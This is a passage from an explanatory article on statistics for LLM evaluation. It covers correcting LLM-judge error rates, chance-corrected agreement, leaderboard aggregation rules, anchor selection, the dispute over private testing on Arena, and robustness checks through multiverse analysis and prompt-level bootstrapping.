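About 85 percent of A's variance comes from estimating the FPR, so labelling more harmless answers would reduce it most. Lee's team provide a rule for dividing the labels after a small pilot sample. In this example, the split would be about four harmless answers for every harmful one.

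An evaluator could instead ignore the judge and use only the human labels. If people label 200 randomly chosen answers from A, the standard error is 2.1 points, less than half that of the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the judge is worth using. The thresholds below apply when TPR equals 1 − FPR, the judge can label unlimited answers, and people label a large random sample. When the true rate is 50 percent, the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone only if the judge is right at least 85 percent of the time. By the same formula, the judge must be right about 93 percent of the time when the true rate is 10 percent, and 99 percent when it is 1 percent. Safety tests often have low rates, so they need especially accurate judges.

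Lee's team tested seven judges on Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. But on AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini met the condition for estimating GPT-4's win rate.

The researchers also tested whether the correction recovers the human ranking of six older models on Arena data. In most runs they used 10 percent of the human-labelled comparisons for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The table shows how often the whole ranking matched the human one, with the average Kendall's tau in brackets.

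| Judge | Calibration share | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% (0.867) | 37% (0.891) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% (0.876) | 40% (0.900) |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% (0.981) | 46% (0.915) |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% (0.948) | 75% (0.967) |

Without correction, Gemini 3 Flash never matched the human ranking, a sign of consistent bias, and correcting for that bias helped. GPT-4.1 already ranked the models mostly correctly, so the correction removed little bias and added noise from the small calibration set. Some neighbouring models have human win rates about six points apart. In a similar test with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the 95 percent intervals for the corrected win rates were roughly ±9 to ±13 points, wide enough to reorder such pairs.

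When 40 percent of the data was used for calibration, the correction also improved GPT-4.1's ranking, to 75 percent. But the smaller test set had made the uncorrected result worse, and GPT-4.1 had achieved 86 percent without correction on the larger test set. An evaluator with a good judge and few human labels may do better to leave the ranking uncorrected and publish the estimated error rates.

Prediction-powered inference, another way to combine human and model labels, takes the judge's overall average and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the calibration set. It can have lower variance, but Lee's team show that it becomes biased if positive items are more common in the calibration set than in the test set. This often happens in safety work, where evaluators collect harmful examples on purpose. The inverted formula avoids this bias if the judge's error rates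 are the same in both sets, which is doubtful when the calibration answers come from a different model.

The simple form of the inverted formula assumes two labels. If ties are allowed, the evaluator must estimate how often the judge mistakes each verdict for each of the others. Wins, losses and ties have six such error rates instead of two, and the evaluator has few examples for estimating the error rates for rare verdicts.

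For very rare harms, it may be better for people to read everything the judge flags. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 0.1 percent, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags about 109 of 10,000 answers, and about 100 of those are harmless. A small error in the estimated false positive rate would badly distort the estimated harm rate, but a person can read 109 answers in a day. The only harmful answers left uncounted are then the ones the judge missed.

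A small test reveals little about rare harms, even with a perfect judge. Kaur calculates that a model with a 0.1 percent harm rate is 0.77 times as likely to give 520 harmless answers in a row as a model with half that rate, so the result hardly distinguishes them. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the safer model is almost 14 times as likely to produce the same result.

### Agreement beyond chance

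Evaluators often choose a judge by how often it agrees with people. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which is another base rate to subtract. Cohen's kappa does this with the formula

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the people assigned their labels independently, each using every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

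When one label is very common, raw agreement and kappa can rank judges differently. Suppose people label 95 of 100 answers as refusals. Judge X labels every answer a refusal, while judge Y tries to tell refusals from other answers.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals labelled correctly, out of 95 | 95 | 87 |
| Other answers labelled correctly, out of 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 91% |
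| Agreement expected by chance | 95% | 84.2% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.43 |

X has the higher raw agreement but is useless for comparing models, because it would label every response from every model a refusal. Y makes more mistakes but can detect when one model refuses less often than another.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the mix of answers. If half the answers were refusals and Y's error rates stayed the same, its kappa would be 0.72 instead of 0.43. Statisticians call an extreme form of this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that when one label covers nearly all the items, chance agreement comes close to observed agreement, and small changes in either can swing kappa widely, even below zero. For comparing models, TPR − FPR is often more useful. It is 0.72 for Y in both mixes, and the judge's errors multiply the true gap between two models by this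 factor.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether answers were safe, then repeated the question with the answers translated into five other languages. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using raw overlap and Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. The two measures ranked Command-A and Claude Haiku 4.5 in opposite orders on answers about regulated advice and automated decisions. Command-A had a higher overlap (98.67 percent versus 80.04 percent) but a much lower alpha (0.09 versus 0.58).

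Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute high overlap with low alpha to judges giving nearly every answer the same label. GPT-4o mini is the extreme case, with 100 percent overlap and no alpha, because alpha is undefined when the labels never vary. But Command-A's low alpha doesn't prove that its labels were wrong, since almost all the answers may really have been safe. In that case, the test had too few unsafe answers to show whether Command-A could recognize one. Self-agreement can't show whether the labels were correct, because a judge can repeat the same mistake in six languages.

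Ties can produce a similar disagreement, though the cause is easy to misidentify. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest raw agreement, 85.1 percent, but ranked fourth by kappa, at 0.484. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first by kappa, at 0.511, with a raw agreement of 84.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from sixth by raw agreement to thirteenth by kappa.

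Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.484 to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because the verdict can be A, B or a tie. But correcting 85 percent for that much chance agreement still gives a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If it does, a kappa of 0.484 with the same chance agreement implies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human verdict in only about 66 percent of all comparisons.

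The change of leader may therefore reflect how each judge handles ties, much as tie counting reordered the systems in the 2010 translation contest. It may also be partly noise, since the raw lead of 0.2 points is at most five comparisons out of 2,391. To separate the effect of chance correction from that of ties, an evaluator should calculate raw agreement and kappa on the same comparisons, both with and without the human ties.

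## Choosing the aggregation method and the opponents

After scoring and correcting the verdicts, the evaluator has to combine them into a ranking. Suppose four models are compared in pairs, 100 times per pair, with no ties. Each row of the table shows how often one model beat the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total wins | Opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
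| A | – | 52 | 52 | 52 | 156 | 3 |
| B | 48 | – | 80 | 90 | 218 | 2 |
| C | 48 | 20 | – | 60 | 128 | 1 |
| D | 48 | 10 | 40 | – | 98 | 0 |

Model A narrowly beats every other model. Model B loses narrowly to A but easily beats C and D. The aggregation method determines whether A or B ranks first.

### Five ways to rank the same verdicts

Copeland's rule gives a model one point for each opponent it beats in more than half of their comparisons. Model A comes first with three points. The size of each majority doesn't matter, so 52 to 48 counts the same as 90 to 10.

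The Borda count adds up all the wins and puts B first. The average win rate gives the same order here, with 72.7 percent for B and 52 percent for A. So does Bradley–Terry, which always ranks models by total wins when every pair has met equally often. A developer deciding whether to replace B with A should look at their direct comparisons, which favour A. Someone who wants the model most likely to beat a randomly chosen rival should pick B.

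Total wins and pooled win rates ignore opponent strength, which matters if some models face stronger opponents than others. *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order* (Lopez, 2012) gives an example with four systems in which the better one always wins. System B loses to A three times and beats C and D once each, for a win rate of 40 percent. System C beats D twice and loses to A and B once each, for 50 percent. C therefore ranks above B, although B is better.

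Bradley–Terry adjusts for the strength of the opponents, but it gives every model a finite score only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In Lopez's example, A never loses, so no finite score fits its results. Bradley–Terry also doesn't account for the order of the verdicts or for any pattern that one score per model can't express.

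Elo updates ratings after each verdict, so the order of the verdicts affects the final ratings. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and then loses 17.5 points, so B finishes about three points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by the same amount.

Each new comparison between two evenly matched models also removes about 9 percent of the influence of their earlier ones, so a result from 50 comparisons ago hardly counts. The rating gap between two equally good models therefore never settles at zero. It typically swings by about 75 points with K at 32 and by about 26 points with K at 4. On Arena's text board in November 2026, 26 points separated first place from tenth.

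Elo ratings depend on the order of the verdicts, so evaluators shuffle the verdicts many times and average the ratings. But *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) found that Elo rankings of language models were still unstable after more than 1,000 shuffles. Averaging over 1,000 orders should reduce a 75-point swing to about 2.4 points, still enough to swap models with nearly equal ratings.

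### Cycles and added competitors

Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent of the time, and C beats A 70 percent of the time. Whatever scores an evaluator chooses,

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0

To match the verdicts, each of these gaps would have to be 0.847 in log-odds, for a total of 2.54. If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50 percent win rate for every pair, which is off by 20 percentage points.

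When some pairs of models meet more often than others, the match counts determine which model ranks first. If A and B have met 1,000 times and the other two pairs 100 times each, the best-fitting scores put A 62 Elo points above C and 124 above B. With the same win rates, C would come first if C and A had met 1,000 times and the other two pairs 100 times each.

Adding a competitor can also change the order of the models already in the table. In the first example, A leads B by 52 to 48 when they are the only two models. Once C joins, B takes the lead with an average win rate of 64 percent, against 52 percent for A. This reversal happens without a cycle, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. It couldn't happen if the verdicts fitted a Bradley–Terry model exactly, because the stronger of two models would also do better against every third one.

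A developer could cause such a change just by releasing a near-copy of a model. In the cycle, all three models average 50 percent. If C's developer adds an identical copy of C, B gains a second easy opponent and rises to 56.7 percent, while A falls to 43.3 percent. Copeland's rule would also put B first, because B now beats two of its three opponents.

Statisticians measure how common such cycles are by counting circular triads, groups of three in which each competitor beats one of the others. If every pair among n competitors has a winner, and competitor i beats s_i opponents, the number of circular triads is

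n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

Five models that beat 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 opponents form 10 triads, of which 8 are transitive and 2 are circular. The maximum possible number of circular triads among five models is five.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) counted these triads for three small open models that judged which of two people should get housing help or emergency care first. Its results imply that about 2 to 5 percent of all groups of three were circular, compared with 25 percent for random choices. Cycles didn't necessarily make the rankings unstable. On three of the four datasets, Qwen 2.5 7B produced the most circular triads but also the most repeatable ranking, though its lead in repeatability was tiny on two of those three.

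### Rankings that changed with the method

Translation contests provided early evidence that the aggregation method matters. Lopez re-ranked 25 contests from 2010 and 2011 and found that only nine had no cycles, including all eight that compared small groups of combined systems. In the 2011 English-to-Czech contest, a system called CU-MARECEK beat each of its nine rivals in direct comparisons, as model A did in the first example. The official score, which counted wins and ties, ranked it third, and so did a score that dropped the ties.

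Lopez proposed choosing the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. Across the 25 contests, the total weight of the contradicted majorities was 396 for this method and between 979 and 1,215 for three kinds of win rate. The method is designed to minimize this total, so the comparison isn't an independent test, but it does show that the win rates often contradicted direct results. In the 2010 French-to-English contest, one system lost to only one rival, by one vote, and still came fourth in the official order.

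Chance could explain many of those cycles. In the French-to-English contest, Lopez's best order contradicted 24 majorities, of which 11 were decided by a single vote and none by more than six. Each pair of systems had about 28 comparisons on average, so equally good systems would often produce majorities of that size. More comparisons might have removed most of the cycles in that contest.

Daynauth's team provides more direct evidence about AI models by comparing Elo and Bradley–Terry with Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko is a version of Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each rating and gives less weight to results against opponents with uncertain ratings. The Markov chain method simulates walkers that move between models, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen comparison, and ranks the models by how much time the walkers spend at each one.

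The team applied all four methods to a balanced dataset (SLAM) and an unbalanced one from Arena. The table shows the range of Spearman correlations between the rankings.

| | SLAM | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 | 57 |
| Comparisons per model | 501 to 529 | 954 to 30,416 |
| Elo and each other method | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.94 |
| Bradley–Terry, Glicko and Markov chain | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.76 to 0.81 |

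Daynauth and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the uneven match-ups on Arena. The two datasets differ in other ways, including their prompts and the number of models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the match-ups.

Tests of the aggregation methods don't show which ranking is right, because no method did best on every measure. Bradley–Terry was best at preserving the order of three models when the first beat the second and the second beat the third, doing so in 77 percent of such cases on Arena, against 68 percent for Elo. But Elo was better at predicting results it hadn't seen, scoring 0.90 to Bradley–Terry's 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score measures how well a method predicts the number of wins, so a method can put models in a good order and still score badly by overstating the gaps between them. The paper recommends Bradley–Terry for small or balanced datasets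 and Glicko for large, uneven ones. It advises against Elo because its results vary too much with K and the order of the verdicts.

### Rankings that hardly changed

A much larger comparison of ranking methods found little disagreement among them. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 methods to 20 models that had attempted each of 120 questions from four mathematics competitions 80 times. The pairwise methods counted a win whenever one model answered a question correctly and the other didn't.

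In each competition, the average Kendall's tau between the ranking by accuracy and the other rankings was between 0.93 and 0.95, so on average only four to six of the 190 pairs of models changed order. Between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same ranking as accuracy. The least similar rankings, with a tau of 0.68 to 0.79 (20 to 30 pairs in a different order), came from methods that weight questions by difficulty and from a few voting rules, such as minimax, which ranks competitors by their worst defeat.

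Some of this agreement follows from the design. When two models attempt the same questions, the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so the model with more wins must also have more correct answers, and the majorities can't form a cycle. Copeland's rule therefore ranks the models by accuracy, as do Borda and Bradley–Terry if they count a tie as half a win. With preference votes, the three methods can produce different rankings.

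Luck affected these rankings more than the choice of method did. When Hariri and colleagues used only one attempt per question, even the best method's ranking had an average tau of 0.78 to 0.86 with the full accuracy ranking. This means about 13 to 21 pairs of models were in the wrong order, several times as many as an average change of method reorders.

Pokharel's team reached a similar conclusion from simulations. They generated contests among 50 competitors with a known true order, then ranked the competitors by Borda, Bradley–Terry and Rank Centrality, another Markov chain method. All three recovered the true order with nearly identical accuracy, which depended mostly on how consistent the comparisons were.

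These simulations also make agreement between the methods more likely. Every pair met once, so Borda and Bradley–Terry had to give the same order, and only Rank Centrality could have given a different one. The team generated the verdicts with a Bradley–Terry model, so any cycles came from chance. The simulations still support the broader point that better data can matter more than a better formula. In another simulation, with 30 competitors, two rankings that each used a random fifth of the pairs agreed with a tau of only about 0.55. Pokharel and colleagues recommend collecting more comparisons when the judge is consistent but the rankings still vary between runs.

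### Why the studies disagree

Much of the contrast comes from how evenly the comparisons were distributed. The methods agreed closely on SLAM, the mathematics questions and the simulated contests, where each pair had been compared about equally often. They agreed less on Arena, where some models had over 30 times as many comparisons as others.

Agreement also depends on how similar the methods are. The 30 variants that Ameli and colleagues tested on Arena votes agreed closely despite the uneven match-ups, but all of them were related to Bradley–Terry. Daynauth's methods work in more varied ways, so their results could differ more.

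Even in balanced data, Copeland and Borda can rank different models first if one model wins narrowly against everyone and another wins easily against most. True cycles make this more likely. Yi Xu, Laura Ruis and colleagues (2025), cited by Pokharel's team, found that model judges produce cycles more often when the answers are close in quality. The problem is therefore probably worst among the top models, where small changes in score also affect rank the most. Frequent ties add to the disagreement between the two methods if some models tie more often than others.

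### Measuring every model against one anchor

The number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, and 22 models already form 231 pairs. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard therefore compare every other model with one anchor model, which takes only 21 pairings. The other models are never compared with each other, so which one leads can depend on the choice of anchor. If C had been the anchor in the first example, B would have led A by 80 percent to 52, even though A beats B in a direct comparison.

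In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They had five model judges compare every pair of 22 models on their answers to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, then ranked the models using each one in turn as the anchor. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Anchor | Kendall's tau with the all-pairs ranking | Kendall's tau with Arena's human ranking |
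|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

With Gemma as the anchor, about five of the 231 pairs were in a different order from the all-pairs ranking, compared with about 21 with o3. The worst anchor, o3, was the strongest model in the set, but weak models such as Llama 4 Maverick also made poor anchors. Another table in the paper gives a range of 0.844 to 0.983 for the same judge, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst anchors is 0.14 in both tables.

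A very strong anchor makes many prompts useless for ranking the other models. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those verdicts don't show which of the losers was better. Averaged over all pairs of models, the two models got different verdicts on 45 percent of prompts when the anchor was o3, compared with 61 percent when it was o3 Mini.

An anchor in the middle works better because of the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Suppose two models are 50 Elo points apart. If the weaker one beats the anchor 50 percent of the time, the stronger one does so 57.1 percent of the time, a difference of about 3.9 standard errors of one score over 750 prompts. If the weaker one wins only 5 percent of the time, the stronger one wins 6.6 percent, a difference of only about two standard errors.

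Even with a good anchor, the benchmark may have too few prompts to detect a small difference between two models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that it takes 617 prompts on which the two models get different verdicts to detect, with 80 percent probability, that one model does better on 55 percent of them. That would require 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor, and 1,012 with the best anchor.

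The choice of anchor affected agreement with the human ranking at least as much as the choice of judge. In comparisons of all pairs, tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514 depending on the judge, a spread of 0.181. With the judge fixed, changing the anchor produced a spread of 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge.

The all-pairs ranking is an imperfect standard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, its tau with the human ranking was only 0.495, and six of the 22 anchors produced rankings with a higher tau. Arena's voters also saw different prompts. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using the best or worst model as an anchor than for using any particular model in the middle.

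The researchers advise comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer, since this takes no more verdicts than comparing each model with an outside anchor. If a new method has an obvious predecessor, the evaluator can compare just those two, without drawing conclusions about other pairs. For a larger ranking, a trial with as few as ten prompts was enough to identify the least informative anchors. Evaluators also have to replace the anchor over time, because a model in the middle of today's ranking will be too weak for next year's.

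### Giving two models the same random numbers

The result of a comparison also depends on which answers the models happen to produce. A language model usually picks each word or part of a word at random, weighted by probability, so two identical copies can answer the same prompt differently, and one may win by luck. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) removes some of this luck by giving the models the same random numbers, so identical copies write identical answers and always tie.

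Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one. Model m gives the good answer with probability p, and a better model m′ gives it with probability p′.

| | Separate random numbers | Shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| m wins | p(1 − p′) | 0 |
| m′ wins | p′(1 − p) | p′ − p |

The difference between the two models' wins is p′ − p in both columns. Sharing the random numbers only turns some wins and losses into ties. Two models therefore keep their order, but three or more may change order if the evaluator counts only outright wins.

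The paper shows this with three models and two prompts. The models' chances of giving the good answer are 40, 48 and 50 percent on the first prompt, and 100, 90 and 89 percent on the second. The half-credit column is calculated from those chances.

| Model | Wins only, separate | Wins only, shared | Half credit, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 15.5% | 5.3% | 50.4% |
| m2 | 15.7% | 2.3% | 49.6% |
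| m3 | 16.2% | 3.0% | 50.0% |

If ties are ignored, m3 comes first and m1 last with separate random numbers, but m1 comes first with shared ones. Giving half credit for ties puts m1 first in both cases, so the reversal comes from ignoring ties as much as from the random numbers.

The effect on real models was smaller. Corvelo Benz's team compared six versions of Llama on 500 prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the models used separate random numbers, the full 8B model and a compressed version of it shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6 and 38.3 percent. When they used the same ones, the full model led alone, by 36.7 to 35.6 percent, but no models swapped places.

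Shared random numbers are most useful for comparing closely related models, such as a model before and after compression. On benchmarks with correct answers, they reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75 percent without changing the expected difference in accuracy. The method requires access to the models' word probabilities, and the version that Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested also requires a common vocabulary, so an outside evaluator can't easily use it to compare closed models from different companies.

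### The dispute over private tests on Arena

Developers can influence a ranking by choosing which versions of their models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues reported that Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the 2025 release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's vision board.

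Picking the highest of several versions' noisy scores produces a score that is too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. Singh's team simulated this effect, but their paper gives two different figures for its size. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a much smaller estimate. The last column of the table shows how widely the versions' scores would have to vary to produce each gain, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

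| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | about 100 points | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, description of the simulation | 20 | about 50 points | 27 points |
| LMArena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | about 11 points | 5 points |

LMArena objected that the critics had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that this choice determined their result. LMArena's own figure, an 11-point gain, is close to what chance alone would produce among 50 equally good versions. If each version received 3,000 votes, sampling noise would have a standard deviation of about six points, or slightly less with ties. Larger gains require real differences between the versions.

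LMArena considers such gains legitimate, because a company that finds and releases its best version has a better model. Singh's team reply, in effect, that the contest is still unfair if a rival gets only one try. In their simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because it had more tries. Both arguments can be right, since the published score may accurately describe the chosen version and still be poor evidence of which company generally builds better models.

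Singh's team also ran a small test on Arena. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The uncertainty was about 20 points either way, so LMArena is right that the difference is within the expected noise. But a company that could keep the higher score would benefit from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

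The part of the gain that comes from noise shrinks as new votes arrive. If Arena pools old and new votes, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 more, and to about one point after 27,000 more. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. By the same calculation, about 6.6 points of the bias could remain when LMArena removed the mark, nearly as much as the first model's lead over the second on Arena's text board in November 2026.

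Neither side is neutral, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena also denied that it had favoured anyone, and said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025.

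The critics also object that Arena shows some models much more often than others. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily share for the startup Reka was 3.3 percent. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. If the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold, uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores, but it makes them less precise for models that appear rarely. A model with a tenth of the votes has about three times the uncertainty. Developers whose models appear more often also collect more user prompts, which they can use for training.

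Removing models can distort the rankings more, because the prompts change over time. Singh's team simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the first kind dominating the early comparisons and the second kind the later ones. Model D lost to B 90 percent of the time on the first kind of task but only 20 percent on the second. When the team removed D halfway through, its poor early results stayed in the data, and B was never compared with D on the tasks where D was stronger. B and C ended up higher than when all four models stayed, and A and D ended up lower.

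## Checking whether a result survives other reasonable choices

Most leaderboards publish one ranking, calculated with one set of conventions. To check whether the ranking depends on those conventions, an evaluator can rescore the same verdicts under different ones. This takes little work, because the evaluator needs new verdicts only when changing the judge, the prompts or the allowed replies.

The steps should come in this order:

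1. State the question, ideally as a decision that the result will inform.
2. Choose the main convention and write it down before seeing any verdicts.
3. List the other conventions that a reasonable person could defend as answers to the same question.
4. Recompute the result under each one, and under their combinations.
5. Test the results against noise.
6. Report how many of the conventions agree with the main result, and name the choice that changes it.

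The third step takes the most judgment. Someone who wants the model most likely to satisfy a random user can leave out rules that only count how many rivals a model beats. If the question is vague, such as which model is better overall, more rules belong on the list.

### Three models under five rules

Suppose a judge compares models A, B and C on the same 100 prompts, with these results:

| Pair | First model wins | Ties | Second model wins |
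|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 34 | 30 | 36 |
| A and C | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B and C | 58 | 12 | 30 |

The evaluator wants to know whether A or B is better overall, and decided in advance to give each model half credit for a tie. The standard errors below treat all 300 verdicts as independent.

| Rule | A | B | Leader | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half credit (main rule) | 59.5% | 57.5% | A by 2.0 points | 5.0 |
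| Wins or ties | 77% | 68% | A by 9.0 points | 5.0 |
| Ties dropped | 64.6% | 59.5% | A by 5.1 points | 6.9 |
| Wins only | 42% | 47% | B by 5.0 points | 5.5 |
| Opponents beaten | 1 | 2 | B | – |

A leads under three of the five rules. A Bradley–Terry fit that counts each tie as half a win also puts A first, by about 10 Elo points. B beats more opponents than A does because it won their direct comparison, 36 to 34.

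A's win rate is 5 points lower than B's, and its tie rate is 14 points higher. If every tie earns the same fixed credit, the two models score equally when that credit is 5/14, or about 0.36, of a win. An evaluator who thinks a tie is worth clearly more than that has a reason to prefer A.

But all of these leads are smaller than two standard errors, so noise could explain any of them. The difference in tie rates is much more certain: 14 points, with a standard error of 2.9. C comes last under every rule, and trails both A and B by nearly four standard errors or more under each of the three fixed-credit rules.

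The evaluator can therefore say that C is the weakest of the three and that A ties more often than B, but not whether A or B is better. An honest summary would be that A scored 2 points higher than B under the planned rule, that this difference is well within the noise, and that counting only wins puts B ahead.

More data might not settle which model is better. If the evaluator used 1,000 prompts and got the same percentages, the standard errors for the fixed-credit rules would fall to between 1.6 and 1.7 points. A would then have a statistically significant lead under the "wins or ties" rule, but B would have one under the "wins only" rule.

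### Why the share of agreeing rules is not a probability

A's lead under three rules out of five doesn't mean A has a 60 percent chance of being better, because nobody drew the five rules at random. An evaluator can also change the share by adding rules that are nearly copies of one another. For example, Bradley–Terry with half credit and Davidson's model must both give the same order as plain half credit here, because every pair has met equally often. Adding them puts A ahead under five rules out of seven, or 71 percent, without adding any evidence.

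Combining the four tie rules with three ways of choosing the opponents gives another share:

| Tie rule | All opponents | C as anchor | A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | A leads | A leads | B leads |
| Half credit | A leads | A leads | B leads |
| Ties dropped | A leads | A leads | B leads |
| Wins only | B leads | B leads | B leads |

A now leads in 6 of 12 cells. B leads whenever the evaluator counts only wins or looks only at the direct comparison, which is more useful to know than the count.

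Psychologists developed this kind of check before AI evaluators took it up. Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed it in 2016 in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Their idea, as described in *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on visualizing such analyses, was to repeat an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. In *Specification Curve Analysis* (2020), Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson described a similar method that plots the results of all the justified analyses side by side. They asked researchers to leave out redundant analyses, which would stop an evaluator from counting half credit for ties three times.

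*IPMAN* reports that scholars tend to use a multiverse analysis to learn which choices matter, and that they tend to argue against treating its results as a distribution of estimates. Bootstrap results can be treated that way because a bootstrap imitates a real random process, the selection of prompts, while no such process selects the conventions in a multiverse analysis.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used a specification curve in a study of whether six models became less safe inside a scaffold, the software that organizes a model's work on a task. The study scored 60,112 answers individually instead of in pairs, but a specification curve works the same way for both. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses and a list of 29 choices that an analyst could make differently. The main curve varied three choices (which benchmarks to include, which models to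 include and how to treat unreadable answers), giving 18 combinations.

A scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a task into parts and merges the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant in all 18 combinations. Another scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, lowered measured safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis. But in a broader exploratory curve, 74.2 percent of 384 combinations showed a significant improvement. Reading that share as a probability would imply that the critic probably helps, which contradicts the main analysis.

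Full agreement can also mislead if all the analyses share a flaw. Splitting up a multiple-choice question often removed the answer options from the parts, which changed the kind of question the model was answering. All 18 combinations used the same model answers, so comparing them could not have revealed this problem. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items moved scores on three benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points. The switch also changed which model did best on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.2 came first with multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 with open-ended ones.

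### Resampling prompts instead of verdicts

The standard errors in the invented test are probably wrong, because the 300 verdicts aren't independent. A's answer to each prompt appears in two comparisons, so a bad answer will probably lose both.

A bootstrap can account for this. The evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each drawn prompt, the evaluator keeps all the verdicts, including both answer orders and any repeated runs. The evaluator then refits any corrections for position or length, recalculates the lead, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the leads form the interval.

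Drawing individual verdicts instead can make the interval far too narrow. If each prompt has m verdicts and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a win rate is larger than it would be with independent verdicts by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts on each of 100 prompts, and verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. Because repeated verdicts on one prompt add little information about other prompts, the variance of the win rate is 5.5 times what it would be if all 1,000 verdicts were independent. If the win rate is about 50 percent, treating the verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, while the correct figure is 3.7.

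Resampling by prompt can also narrow the interval for the difference between two models. If both models do badly against C on the same prompts, those prompts lower both scores, and the effect mostly cancels out in the difference. This is a reason to bootstrap the difference directly instead of comparing two separate intervals.

On a site like Arena, where most prompts are unique, the voter may be a more important unit to resample than the prompt. A visitor who votes 50 times has the same tastes each time. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, point out that ordinary bootstrap intervals assume independent votes, which repeated votes by the same or similar people are not. An evaluator who has anonymous voter IDs can resample voters instead of individual votes.

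### Arena's rank spread

Arena calculates the two ends of a model M's rank spread from the intervals around the scores:

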